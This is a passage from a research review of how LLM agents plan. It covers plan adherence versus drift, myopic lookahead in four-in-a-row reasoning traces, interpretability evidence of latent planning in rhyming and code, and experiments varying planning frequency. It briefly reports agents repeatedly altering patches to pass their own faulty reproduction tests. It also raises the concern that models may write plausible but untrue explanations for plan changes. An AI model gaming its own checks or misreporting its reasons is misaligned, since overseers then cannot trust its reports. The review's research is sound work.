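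Newer models can still diagnose a problem and respond badly. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks and explain each week's order in writing. The models identified 84% to 88% of hidden problems such as port congestion, usually within a week, but two of the four ended up with higher costs than a simple rule that didn't use any of the warning signs.

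When congestion lasted for weeks and demand was rising, the shop ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks that the agent had diagnosed correctly. Some of those shortages may have been unavoidable, since severe problems are also the easiest to notice. The two weakest models ran out least often in such weeks, apparently because they overspent on protection. An agent can diagnose the problem correctly and still misjudge how much to order, so these results reflect poor judgment as well as any failure to act on a stated belief.

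### Revision or drift

An agent should depart from its plan when the plan turns out to be wrong, so a low adherence score isn't necessarily a bad sign. One of Oota and colleagues' ALFWorld agents had to heat a tomato and put it in the garbage can. It wrote one plan for finding the tomato in the fridge and another for finding it on the countertop. It opened the fridge, then took the tomato from the countertop. This looks like following the plan because the agent had allowed for both locations, but the same actions would have counted as a departure if it had planned only for the fridge.

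The agent then put the tomato in the microwave and spent most of its remaining actions opening, closing, examining and using the microwave. The published list of actions ends before the agent reaches the garbage can. This looks much more like drift, where an agent loses track of its plan without a reason to change it.

The ordered-match check allows detours but counts any skipped or reordered step as a failure, whatever the reason. Liu and colleagues' score doesn't account for reasons either, but they don't treat full compliance as the aim. They describe GPT-5 mini's tendency to skip reproducing easy bugs as adaptation and say that strict compliance is "neither necessary nor always beneficial".

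Jia and colleagues address the problem most directly. An agent that departs from its plan can get full marks for adherence only if it explains why and the cause was unforeseen and external. If it writes a new plan, the judge compares its later actions with that one. The judge of plan quality also considers what prompted the change and whether the new plan deals with it. This is a reasonable standard for a person reading the trajectory, but a model can write a convincing explanation for a change that had some other cause, and an agent that revises its plan sensibly without explaining why loses marks.

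In Schmied and colleagues' experiment, the model probably didn't revise its plan, because it received no new information between calculating the scores and pressing the button. Revision is harder to rule out in most agent tasks, where every action produces a new observation that might justify a change.

An experimenter could distinguish revision from drift by rerunning the agent from just before it departed from its plan and changing the fact that might have justified the departure. Suppose the agent with the mug skips the cleaning step after finding that the mug is clean. The experimenter reruns it from that point 20 times with a clean mug and 20 times with a dirty one. The agent is revising its plan if it skips cleaning in 19 of the clean-mug runs and 1 of the dirty-mug runs, and drifting if it skips cleaning in 15 of each. An agent with a habit of cleaning only dirty mugs would also pass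 this test, so it works better on tasks where one discovery should change several later steps.

A second test is to remind the agent of its plan. An agent that lost track of the plan should return to the missing step after rereading it, while one that dropped the step for a good reason should still leave it out. Success rates were higher with Liu and colleagues' reminders, which suggests that some of the original departures were drift. But an overly obedient agent might return to a step it was right to drop, so the reminder is most useful when combined with the test using clean and dirty mugs.

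Agents can also fail by not revising their plans. Liu and colleagues found 31 cases, across the four models, in which a model consistently fixed a bug only when it had no plan. Typically, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test, and it then kept changing its patch to pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though the researchers suspect it may have seen some of these fixes in training. One of Jia and colleagues' agents wrote a new plan after its first two steps had failed, but the new plan was identical to the old one.

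## Whether the lookahead in reasoning traces decides the move

Unlike most declared plans, a reasoning trace also contains futures that the model considers and rejects, such as "if I play here, they block there". Comparing the trace with what the model did can't show whether those futures affected the move, because most of them never happen. Researchers have to find out whether the model would move differently if the trace contained other futures, or none.

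Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tried to do this with four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is less common online than chess, so models are less likely to have memorized good moves.

### From a trace to a tree

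In the tournament, 27 models played 1,404 games, four between each pair. The companies behind models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 release only summaries of the models' reasoning, so the analysis covers the 14 models with complete traces, 13 of which are open-weight. These 14 models produced 9,696 traces.

GPT-5 then acted as a judge and turned each trace into a search tree. The current position is the root. Moves the model considered playing are at depth 1, the replies it expected from the opponent are at depth 2, the model's next moves are at depth 3, and so on. Each level is one ply, a single move by one player. The judge had to include only moves that the trace named.

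To check the judge, a person drew the trees for 140 traces by hand. The judge's trees had the same maximum depth as the hand-drawn ones in 98.6% of the traces and matched them exactly in 75%. When the trees differed, they typically differed by a single move, and the judge didn't systematically miss deeper moves.

The hand-drawn trees contain 800 candidate moves, 186 replies by the opponent and 164 later moves, so at least three quarters of the candidates had no reply attached. These models mostly listed moves and evaluated them without considering how the opponent would respond.

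### Minimax on a small tree

A tree affects a decision only if information from its deeper levels gets back to the first move. The standard method is minimax backup. A scoring formula, or heuristic, rates the positions at the ends of the branches. The player then works backwards, assuming that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the player and that the player will pick the best move in return:

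*V*(*s*) = *h*(*s*) if the tree stops at position *s*
*V*(*s*) = max *V*(*s*′) if it is the player's turn
*V*(*s*) = min *V*(*s*′) if it is the opponent's turn

Here *h* is the heuristic and *s*′ stands for the positions that can follow *s* in the tree.

The numbers in this example come from an illustration in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023), a study of people playing the same game. A player considers moves A and B. The position after A scores 2.3 and the one after B scores 1.8, so A looks better. The player then thinks of three replies to A, which lead to positions worth 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2. The opponent will choose the first, so A is worth 0.3 and the player should prefer B.

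Chen and colleagues compared four rules for predicting a model's move from the tree in its reasoning trace. The full-tree rule values each move by minimax backup. The myopic rule scores only the position right after each move. The discounted rule combines the two, with weight γ on the backed-up value and 1 − γ on the immediate score. The no-tree rule scores every legal move, including those the model never mentioned, without using the trace. Each rule gives a move a probability proportional to exp(value).

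| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Chance of playing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 0.3 | 1.8 | not considered | 18% |
| Myopic | 2.3 | 1.8 | not considered | 62% |
| Discounted, γ = 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | not considered | 38% |
| No tree | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 35% |

If the model plays A, the myopic rule predicted the move best. Over thousands of moves, the rule that gives the highest probabilities to the moves the models played best describes how they choose.

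The heuristic counts each side's patterns, such as two or three pieces in a row, and adds a bonus for pieces near the center. The researchers fitted its weights separately for each model.

### Wide trees and myopic choices

Models with larger search trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B also built larger trees and won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that search helps, but higher effort also gives the model more tokens for other tasks, such as reading the board correctly.

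The trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.78 plies and a range of 1.00 to 3.48 across models. Breadth, the number of candidate first moves, predicted a model's win rate, and depth did not improve the prediction once the researchers controlled for breadth. Because there were so few models, and those that searched deeper also tended to search more widely, the data can't rule out a modest benefit from depth.

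The comparison of the four rules covered 13 models and excluded Llama-3.3-70B, which had too few usable trees. The myopic rule beat the full-tree rule for all 13. On turns where only one of these two rules predicted the move correctly, the myopic rule was correct 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The discounted rule can fall anywhere between the two depending on γ, but the best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model, which puts it near the myopic rule.

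The no-tree rule did worse than the myopic one, so knowing which moves a model considered helps predict the move it plays. But part of that advantage comes from how the turns were selected, because the researchers excluded every turn on which the model played a move that wasn't in its tree.

They also ran two checks on the main result. In the first, they generated artificial choices from each rule and tested whether their method could identify the rule, which it did for 12 of the 13 models. In the second, they replaced the heuristic with a more general one, in case the original had favored shallow evaluation. The myopic rule still fitted every model better. γ was zero for ten models, 0.21 and 0.23 for two others, and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. In the small example, any γ above 0.25 switches the choice from A to B, so "myopic" may be too strong for that last model.

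### What the fit leaves open

"Myopic" here means that a model's choice ignores the deeper moves in its trace. The choice can still take the future into account, unlike those of the greedy policies in Wang and colleagues' propositions. The heuristic counts the opponent's three-in-a-rows, which matter only because of what the opponent could do next. A player who always blocks a row of three responds to a danger one move away without writing that move down. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats also won more games.

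The full-tree rule may also represent lookahead poorly when the trees are this incomplete. In the example, A drops from 2.3 to 0.3 because the player examined a strong reply to it, while B stays at 1.8 only because the player didn't look for replies. If models explore their favorite moves most, the full-tree rule will tend to undervalue the moves they go on to play. The artificial choices don't rule this out, because they show only that the method can tell the two rules apart, not that real models follow either one. A model might also ignore most of its deeper lines but act on the occasional one that ends in a forced win, which would barely change an average over all turns.

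### Cutting pieces out of the trace

Chen and colleagues' other experiment, which does not use the scoring formula, tested edited reasoning traces from three models. Claude Opus 4.7 first labeled each paragraph by its role, the candidate move it belonged to, and the depth of the moves in it. The researchers then edited the traces, gave each one back to the model that wrote it, and had that model choose a move again with almost no room for further reasoning.

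The table shows how often each of the three models changed its move. The researchers always removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision, since the model could otherwise just repeat it.

| What they removed | From the chosen move's branch | From the largest rejected branch |
|---|---|---|
| The whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The branch, except paragraphs naming only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
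| The branch, except those and paragraphs naming only replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Removing only the announcement of the chosen move from the trace changed at most 2.1% of moves. Removing everything about the chosen move changed far more, so the trace does affect the choice. But restoring the paragraphs that named only first moves brought back nearly all the original choices, and also restoring the opponent's replies added at most 2.1 percentage points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shallowest evaluation of each candidate drives the choice.

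This is good evidence that the models didn't need to see the deeper lines when they chose a move, but weaker evidence that those lines never mattered. Suppose a model works through five plies, finds that a move wins by force and then writes, "So (1,4) is very strong." That sentence names only a first move, so the researchers put it back in the trace. The model can then choose correctly from this verdict without the analysis that produced it. To rule this out, the researchers would have to remove the verdicts too, or stop the trace before the model reaches one.

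### The comparison with people

Chen and colleagues contrast the average of 1.78 plies with a depth of four to six for people. The human figure comes from van Opheusden and colleagues. They had no traces to read, so they fitted a model with a hidden search tree to people's moves and took the length of its best line as the planning depth. The model also predicted how long people thought and where they looked, which supports the view that people search.

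The figure is less certain, because players' own accounts suggested smaller numbers, and van Opheusden and colleagues caution that the later moves in such a plan are only loosely worked out. Their model often keeps searching after its decision has stopped changing, and the estimated depth falls when they add a rule for stopping early. A fairer comparison would fit the same hidden-tree model to the moves of both people and language models.

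The claim that human expertise rests mainly on deeper search also slightly overstates the human data. Over five sessions, players gained about 90 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute about 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Practice matters too, since the expert model in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, which searches to a depth of about five, represents people who had played for hours. According to Chen and colleagues, people who are new to a game simulate it quickly and shallowly. Language models that have had little exposure to four-in-a-row may be more like these beginners.

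The analysis leaves out the strongest models in the tournament because their full traces were secret, and newer models may search differently. A model may also look ahead in its internal computation without writing anything down. The analysis covers only one game, played on a small board where many threats are visible at a glance.

### When a verdict is enough

Experiments on other tasks confirm that written reasoning can control an action, and suggest which parts do. In Okcu and colleagues' grid-world experiments, the model usually settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning. They also transplanted the beginning of the reasoning for one decision into another situation and forced the model to choose immediately. It gave the move associated with the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 60% to 67%, compared with 13% to 17% for the move it had originally made in that situation.

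A single assertion that contains no lookahead can also decide the move. When the researchers added a statement that the model's second-choice move was correct, the model always changed its choice if its confidence had been below 70%, and did so 62.5% of the time if its confidence had been at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, found something similar in a task where agents had to archive files without touching locked ones. Occasionally, a message announced that a file's lock status had changed, but not whether the file was now locked. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file hit a locked one, compared with about 2% with reasoning.

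The researchers then swapped the reasoning between paired histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file with its own reasoning, but it did in 43 of 114 pairs with reasoning written for the unlocked version. When the researchers edited only the trace's statements about the lock, the move changed in just one pair. The agent seems to have followed the trace's conclusion about what to do, even when the stated facts no longer supported it.

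Restoring a verdict restored the move, as expected if the four-in-a-row models work in the same way. This result is equally consistent with a model that did not use its deeper analysis and one that used it to reach the verdict but did not use it again to choose the move.

How much the reasoning matters also depends on how hard the task is. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted an error into one step of a model's reasoning, deleted the steps after it and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then gave a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning problems. The inserted errors varied in kind, but the pattern held when Jia and Mu compared errors of the same kind. A model that can pick the right move without analysis has little use for it, so deeper lines may matter more in positions that are difficult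 for the model. Chen and colleagues' averages mix easy and hard turns, so they can't show whether this is the case.

### Are the imagined futures worth following?

A model has good reason to ignore its predictions if they are unreliable. Chen and Chen (2026) tested this in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* with a scaffold that makes a model predict the result of each possible action and then score the actions with those predictions in view. They used 1,590 decisions from the household game ALFWorld and three open models.

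When the researchers replaced the predictions with the true results, the models chose the best action 8 to 11 percentage points more often than with no lookahead. When they reversed the results, making successful actions appear to fail and failed ones appear to succeed, accuracy fell by 7.5 to 9.8 points. The results supplied to the models therefore affected their choices, but the models' own predictions changed accuracy by about one point at most.

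In one case, an incorrect written lookahead decided Llama-8B's move. The agent was already at a garbage can that contained the CD it needed. It rated taking the CD at 7.34 out of 9 and going to the garbage can at 6.82. It then wrote a lookahead in which it arrived at the can and discovered the CD. This raised the rating for going to the can to 7.47, so the agent chose that useless move.

The predictions were more useful over whole games. Qwen-27B succeeded in 90.3% of games with them and 81.3% without, although only about a third of the predicted objects were there. A note that only repeated the agent's earlier observations of each place gave two thirds of the same benefit, so most of the gain came from repeating information the agent already had.

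Predictions get harder when other players are involved. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) had models choose between possible orders in the board game Diplomacy by predicting the board after each one. When there were more options, the models predicted a larger benefit from the order they preferred, but the actual benefit didn't grow. Each added option is another chance to overestimate, and models are more likely to choose an option they overestimate. Chen and colleagues mention this kind of unreliability as a possible reason for the myopia they found, in which case ignoring distant moves would be sensible.

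Training also affects whether a model's reasoning matches its move. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to play chess in two ways before applying reinforcement learning. Training on single best moves produced reasoning that was inconsistent with the move the model then played. Training on sequences of four to six plies produced reasoning that matched the move, with about the same playing strength. This result suggests that a mismatch between reasoning and action isn't a fixed property of language models, although a matching trace could still be a justification for a move the model had already chosen.

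### A test for deep lookahead

Strong play alone doesn't show that a player looks ahead, as *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) also notes in a review of chess research. A test therefore needs positions where shallow and deep lookahead lead to different moves. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes puzzles of this kind, in which people trace a path through a grid to collect gems without visiting any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solves some of the puzzles, but in others it leads to a dead end, and the player has to think up to eight gems ahead.

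The same could be done in four-in-a-row with pairs of positions that differ by one piece. In both positions, move A looks better than move B right after it is played. A is in fact better in the first position, but in the second, the extra piece gives the opponent a winning reply three plies later. The experimenter would take the model's trace for the first position, replace only the lines about those later plies with the corresponding lines from the second position's trace, and delete everything after them, including any verdict on A. The model would then continue reasoning and choose a move.

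If the deeper lines matter, the model should switch to B in particular. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses edits with a known target answer because a model that is merely disrupted by an edit could give any answer. The experimenter should also make an equally large edit to the branch of some third move, which shouldn't affect the choice between A and B. Moving the refutation from three plies away to five and then seven would show how far ahead the lookahead still affects the choice. A model might detect that the new lines don't match its board and ignore them, so the experimenter would have to read the continuations as well as count which moves the model chooses.

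## Evidence of planning inside the models

A model could also plan ahead without writing the plan down, even though it produces one token at a time. For every token it reads or writes, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. Only the final layer's output directly determines the next token, but the model can use the other activations when it processes later tokens. Activations at the start of a sentence could therefore represent the word that will end it and influence every word in between.

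### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations. If a probe can predict the last word of a poem's second line from the activations at the end of the first, those activations contain information about that word. The model may not use the information, though. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict the model's output many numbers ahead, but continuing the series takes no planning. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself from other information in the activations.

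In an intervention, researchers change a model's activations and check whether the output changes as predicted, which tests whether the model uses the information in them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on a model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. A probe recovered the positions of the pieces from the activations, though it was powerful enough that it might have worked them out itself. But when the researchers edited the model's internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, so it evidently used something close to what the probe had found.

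The Othello board that researchers found inside the model represents the current state of the game. To find planning, they have to find a similar representation of something the model hasn't written yet.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for planning inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the model. Its units, called features, often correspond to recognizable concepts, such as the word "rabbit". They gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

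*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line of a rhyming poem. The researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead, expecting it to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". Most importantly, the words before the rhyme changed too, from "like a starving", which leads naturally to an animal, to "a powerful", which leads to "habit". The researchers also found that the "rabbit" features had promoted the word "like" through features for comparisons. Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a feature for "green" had an effect only when done at the line break.

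In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with the injected word 70% of the time. A poem about boxes of books, for example, continued with shelves "vibrant and green". The model can therefore write towards a supplied target, but the experiment doesn't measure how often it picks one itself. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may have improvised the others, or the method may have missed the features. They also say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

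A single target word is also closer to a goal than to a full plan, which represents several future actions. The experiment does not show that the model had represented "like a starving" at the line break. It may have chosen the target word at that point and improvised the words leading up to it.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen distinguish forward planning from backward planning, which the rabbit experiment combines. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier text that leads up to the word. They use the term "latent planning" only when both conditions hold.

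A model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas". If removing that representation stopped it from writing "Austin" later, this would be forward planning. But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was, so there is no backward planning.

One simple test of planning uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model needs some information about the next noun. Five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters were tested. All five usually got "a" right, but this is weak evidence of planning because "a" is the more common article. When the sentence required "an", the two smallest models always wrote "a", the middle two did better, and only the largest was right more than 80% of the time.

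In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the indefinite article. Setting these features to zero made the model less likely to write "an" correctly. Multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed made it much more likely to succeed, and this also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect on sentences that required "a". The models seem to write "a" by default and need the planned noun only to write "an".

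The planned word here is only one word away, and a model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word. The researchers address this with a second task, in which "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with "is 1". A model would be unlikely to store "is 1 dog" as one word, and the features worked in a similar way. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction but produced sentences like "there are 1 dog", so they failed by not using the answer early enough to choose the right verb.

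Couplets require planning further ahead. The largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. When the researchers weakened the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those from another couplet, the model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so it did plan ahead.

Hanna and Ameisen tested for backward planning by taking second lines written with and without this change, removing the last word of each, and having the altered model complete them. The model was about as likely to produce the new rhyme in either case, so the words written with the change hadn't made that rhyme easier to reach. They conclude that these models write most of the line with little planning and look back for the rhyming sound near the end. They found a few signs of shorter plans, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

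### Why another study found planning in every model

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, reports implicit planning in all 23 open models tested, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters.

Researchers averaged a model's activations over many first lines that ended in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activations at the end of a new first line. One model had followed a line about a house of reddish brick with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". After the change, it favored "sun and rain" as the ending of the second line.

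They then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had each model fill in the missing word using only the rest of the second line. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. When the line had been written under the altered rhyme, they tended to produce that rhyme instead. The upcoming rhyme had evidently influenced the words before it.

Differences between the two studies' tests explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the altered rhyme in place, so the model had a strong clue about the rhyme whatever the rest of the line contained. Maar and colleagues removed that clue, which makes their test more sensitive to slight preparation. They also compared each model with chance, so a model with a billion parameters can pass without planning often or well. The results are compatible if small models prepare slightly for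 the coming rhyme but rarely build a line around it.

Altering a model's activations at the last word of the first line is also an ambiguous test of planning. A model that doesn't plan would still produce the wrong rhyme if it retrieved the sound from that word only when a rhyme was due. The line break is a better place to intervene because it has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there must come from the model's own processing.

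### Information that a model has but doesn't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared probes and interventions at the line break in rhyming poems. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations there. In ordinary text, probes predicting the same distance ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so this information was specific to the poems.

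The researchers then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other poem's rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect at the line break but worked well at the earlier rhyming word. These two models had information about the rhyme at the line break but got the rhyme from the earlier word. Using only probes, the researchers would have concluded that all three models plan in the same way. The main experiment used just five pairs of poems, so the 63% figure is imprecise, but the difference between the models is clear.

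Smaller models seem to choose their rhymes even later. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) injected features for new rhymes into Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one poem, the model had only the last word left to write, after "And found a hidden passage". Injecting "around" at the final position raised that word's probability from almost zero to about 46%, but injecting it at any earlier position did nothing. Jacopin first presented this as a replication of the Anthropic result, but a July 2026 correction reports that the line break has no effect in these models. The rest of the line is already written at the position where the injection works, so the model is choosing its next word rather than planning a later one.

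### Planning and improvising in code

Poems have the advantage that researchers know where to look for the target. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set out criteria that don't depend on a known position. A model is planning for a later token if a feature at an earlier point meets two conditions:

- the feature promotes that later token
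- suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes at least one token on the way, and removes the later token from the output

If suppressing the feature affects the later token only when it is done just before that token, the model is improvising. The test excludes cases where the later token already appears in the prompt or where suppressing the feature turns the output into nonsense.

Given the line about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes as well as Haiku's line, but no feature met both conditions. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last step. Two models can therefore solve the same task, one by planning and the other by improvising, and nobody could tell which was which from the poems alone.

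The researchers also examined 60 short Python tasks that the model solved correctly. They could classify 24, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one planning task, the program had to sort pairs of items by the second item, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for the later "1" was already active when the model was about to write the comma before the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead and left out the rule.

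This example meets the criteria, but it is weaker evidence than the rabbit example. Closing the bracket ends the instruction, so the "1" would have disappeared even if the model had not planned it. The feature might also represent the request to sort by the second item, which the model had already read. In a couplet, the line continues either way, so the researchers can check whether it leads to a different ending.

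An earlier version of the same model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, it had features for two competing continuations of a formula, and it wrote the correct formula when the researchers suppressed the features for the wrong one. Instruction training may therefore help a model choose between plans it could already form, though the evidence comes from only a handful of cases.

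### An answer that appears only at the last step

A reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens, so it offers more room for planning than a line of verse. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations at each point in a trace to predict the next few tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer. Their twelve tasks ranged from common-sense questions to competition mathematics. They tested Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on these tasks.

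In the parity task, the model receives a list of digits and must determine whether a particular digit appears an even or odd number of times. It goes through the list and keeps count. The table shows the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Point in the reasoning | Qwen3-32B | Model trained on the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| After the third-to-last digit | 0.52 | 0.51 |
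| After the second-to-last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| After the last digit | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The whole list was in the prompt, so either model could have computed the answer by processing just one digit further, but the probe found no sign that either had. Xu and colleagues call this a myopic horizon, in which activations mostly support the next small step.

The result is good evidence that the models didn't work out the answer in advance and then write reasoning for show. It is weaker evidence that they had no plan, because a plan needn't include the final answer. Someone counting a jar of coins doesn't know the total until the end, but may have decided at the start to count them all and write down the total.

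The other two probes address the plan more directly, but neither is conclusive. In the trained model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time only for the next two tokens, except in tasks with a very regular structure. This doesn't rule out a plan, because a model might have decided to check a second case before choosing the words for it. The probes also predicted the length of the reasoning poorly in most tasks. They did well on parity, but there the length depends on the number of digits in the prompt.

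On questions that mostly test knowledge, the probe could often detect a hint of the answer from the first few tokens. These early hints were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning first. Xu and colleagues therefore interpret them as a rough impression rather than the result of a hidden chain of reasoning.

### False first steps

A model may also plan further ahead as it writes. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) proposes that a model is uncertain at first because a human's prompt differs from the text it would generate, and that its early plan shifts as its own text accumulates, then settles.

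In one experiment, researchers had two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters write 60 guesses at the heights of random people, and tried to predict later guesses from the models' activations. The predictions quickly got worse for guesses further ahead. But predictions eight tokens ahead, or about three guesses, improved as the sequence went on. Late in the sequence, the activations accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in later guesses in Llama and close to all of it in Qwen.

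The proposal could explain this result, but so could simple repetition. The researchers had the models always write the most likely token, which tends to make long outputs repetitive, and a repeating list is as easy to predict as 0, 2, 4, 6. They didn't intervene on the activations, so they can't tell whether the models had a firmer plan or the sequence was just more predictable.

In a second experiment, the models continued a list of random numbers. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after a list from a real random generator, but 9.4 after a list it had written itself. Qwen's first numbers differed too little between the two conditions to establish an effect. The Llama result supports the idea that a model can continue its own text more easily, but a biased first number is not by itself evidence about whether the model plans ahead.

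### Choosing an ending and finding one out

The rabbit and parity results are compatible because the first task involves a choice and the second a calculation. A poet can choose a rhyme before writing the line, because any suitable word will do. But the model has to work out whether a list contains an odd number of sevens, and if it can't do so in one pass through its layers, it has to write out the steps. A model could therefore choose the last word of a line early and still be unable to predict the result of a calculation before finishing it.

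Signs of planning tend to grow with size within each family of models, but size isn't the only factor, since Llama-3.1-70B didn't use the line break and the much smaller Gemma-3-27B did. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn and that ordinary training does little to encourage it, as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, but that reinforcement learning may encourage it more. Most of this research used small open models, so its negative results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

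The best-supported conclusion is that some models choose a word several tokens ahead and adjust what they write to reach it. They do this only for some tasks, through mechanisms that seem specific to each task. There is no good evidence yet of a general internal planner.

### From words to actions

In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break. A single command from a coding agent can be longer than that, so a model could plan every rhyme without representing the action after its next one.

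Arghal and colleagues looked for such a representation in GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through a grid. They trained a probe to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. Using activations from just after the model's reasoning, the best probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with about 42% using activations from just before it. For longer sequences, the activations from before reasoning gave better predictions. Probes using them got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the broader route to the next move.

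The activations also contained a rough map with the agent and the goal on it, so the probe itself might have computed a likely route from the map. The researchers tried to prevent this by keeping the probe small, and a larger one wasn't consistently better, which is evidence against this possibility. But when they swapped activations between grids, the agent's move changed only if they swapped every layer at once. They haven't shown that the sequence the probe found guides the agent's actions.

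An agent also has less need to store a plan internally, because it can write the plan down and reread it at every step. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) measured how much such a plan affects later activations. They had Llama-3.1-70B write a list of steps during household tasks in ALFWorld, then replayed the same actions and observations with and without the exchange that contained the plan. They compared the activations just before each action. The average difference in direction was 0.45 at the first action after the plan and 0.11 at the second, where 0 means no difference.

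The plan may have kept influencing the agent even though the difference declined quickly, because the replay without the plan still contained the thoughts and actions that the plan had led to. The two records also differed in length, which can itself change activations. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, the difference grew over time instead.

The researchers also tested agents that had lost most of their record. An agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history, 22.0% with only its instructions and the last four messages, and 20.7% when it also kept its plan. The researchers no longer have the results for individual tasks, so they can't say how precise these figures are. A plan to wash a mug may be of little help to an agent that no longer has any record of where the mug was.

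## Experiments that vary how much an agent plans

Keeping the plan didn't help Mehta and Datta's agents when they had lost most of their record. A broader test is to make the same agent plan more or less often and compare the results. A written plan may be redundant if the agent already plans. Asking for one should also change little if the agent only improvises, unless the plan affects its later choices.

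Both ideas can therefore explain why writing a plan makes no difference. An improvement is more informative because it shows that writing the plan changed what the agent did. However, the change may have come from the extra computation involved in writing the plan rather than from the plan itself.

### Never, always or every four steps

*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2026) varied how often agents planned in two environments. One, Crafter, is a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. In the other, the agent moves through a network towards a target but sees only the connections near its current position.

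Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, played each game 100 times in each setting. One agent wrote only its next action. The others also wrote a plan, either at every step or at fixed intervals, and followed the latest plan in between. These are the results for Crafter:

| When the agent planned | Score | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
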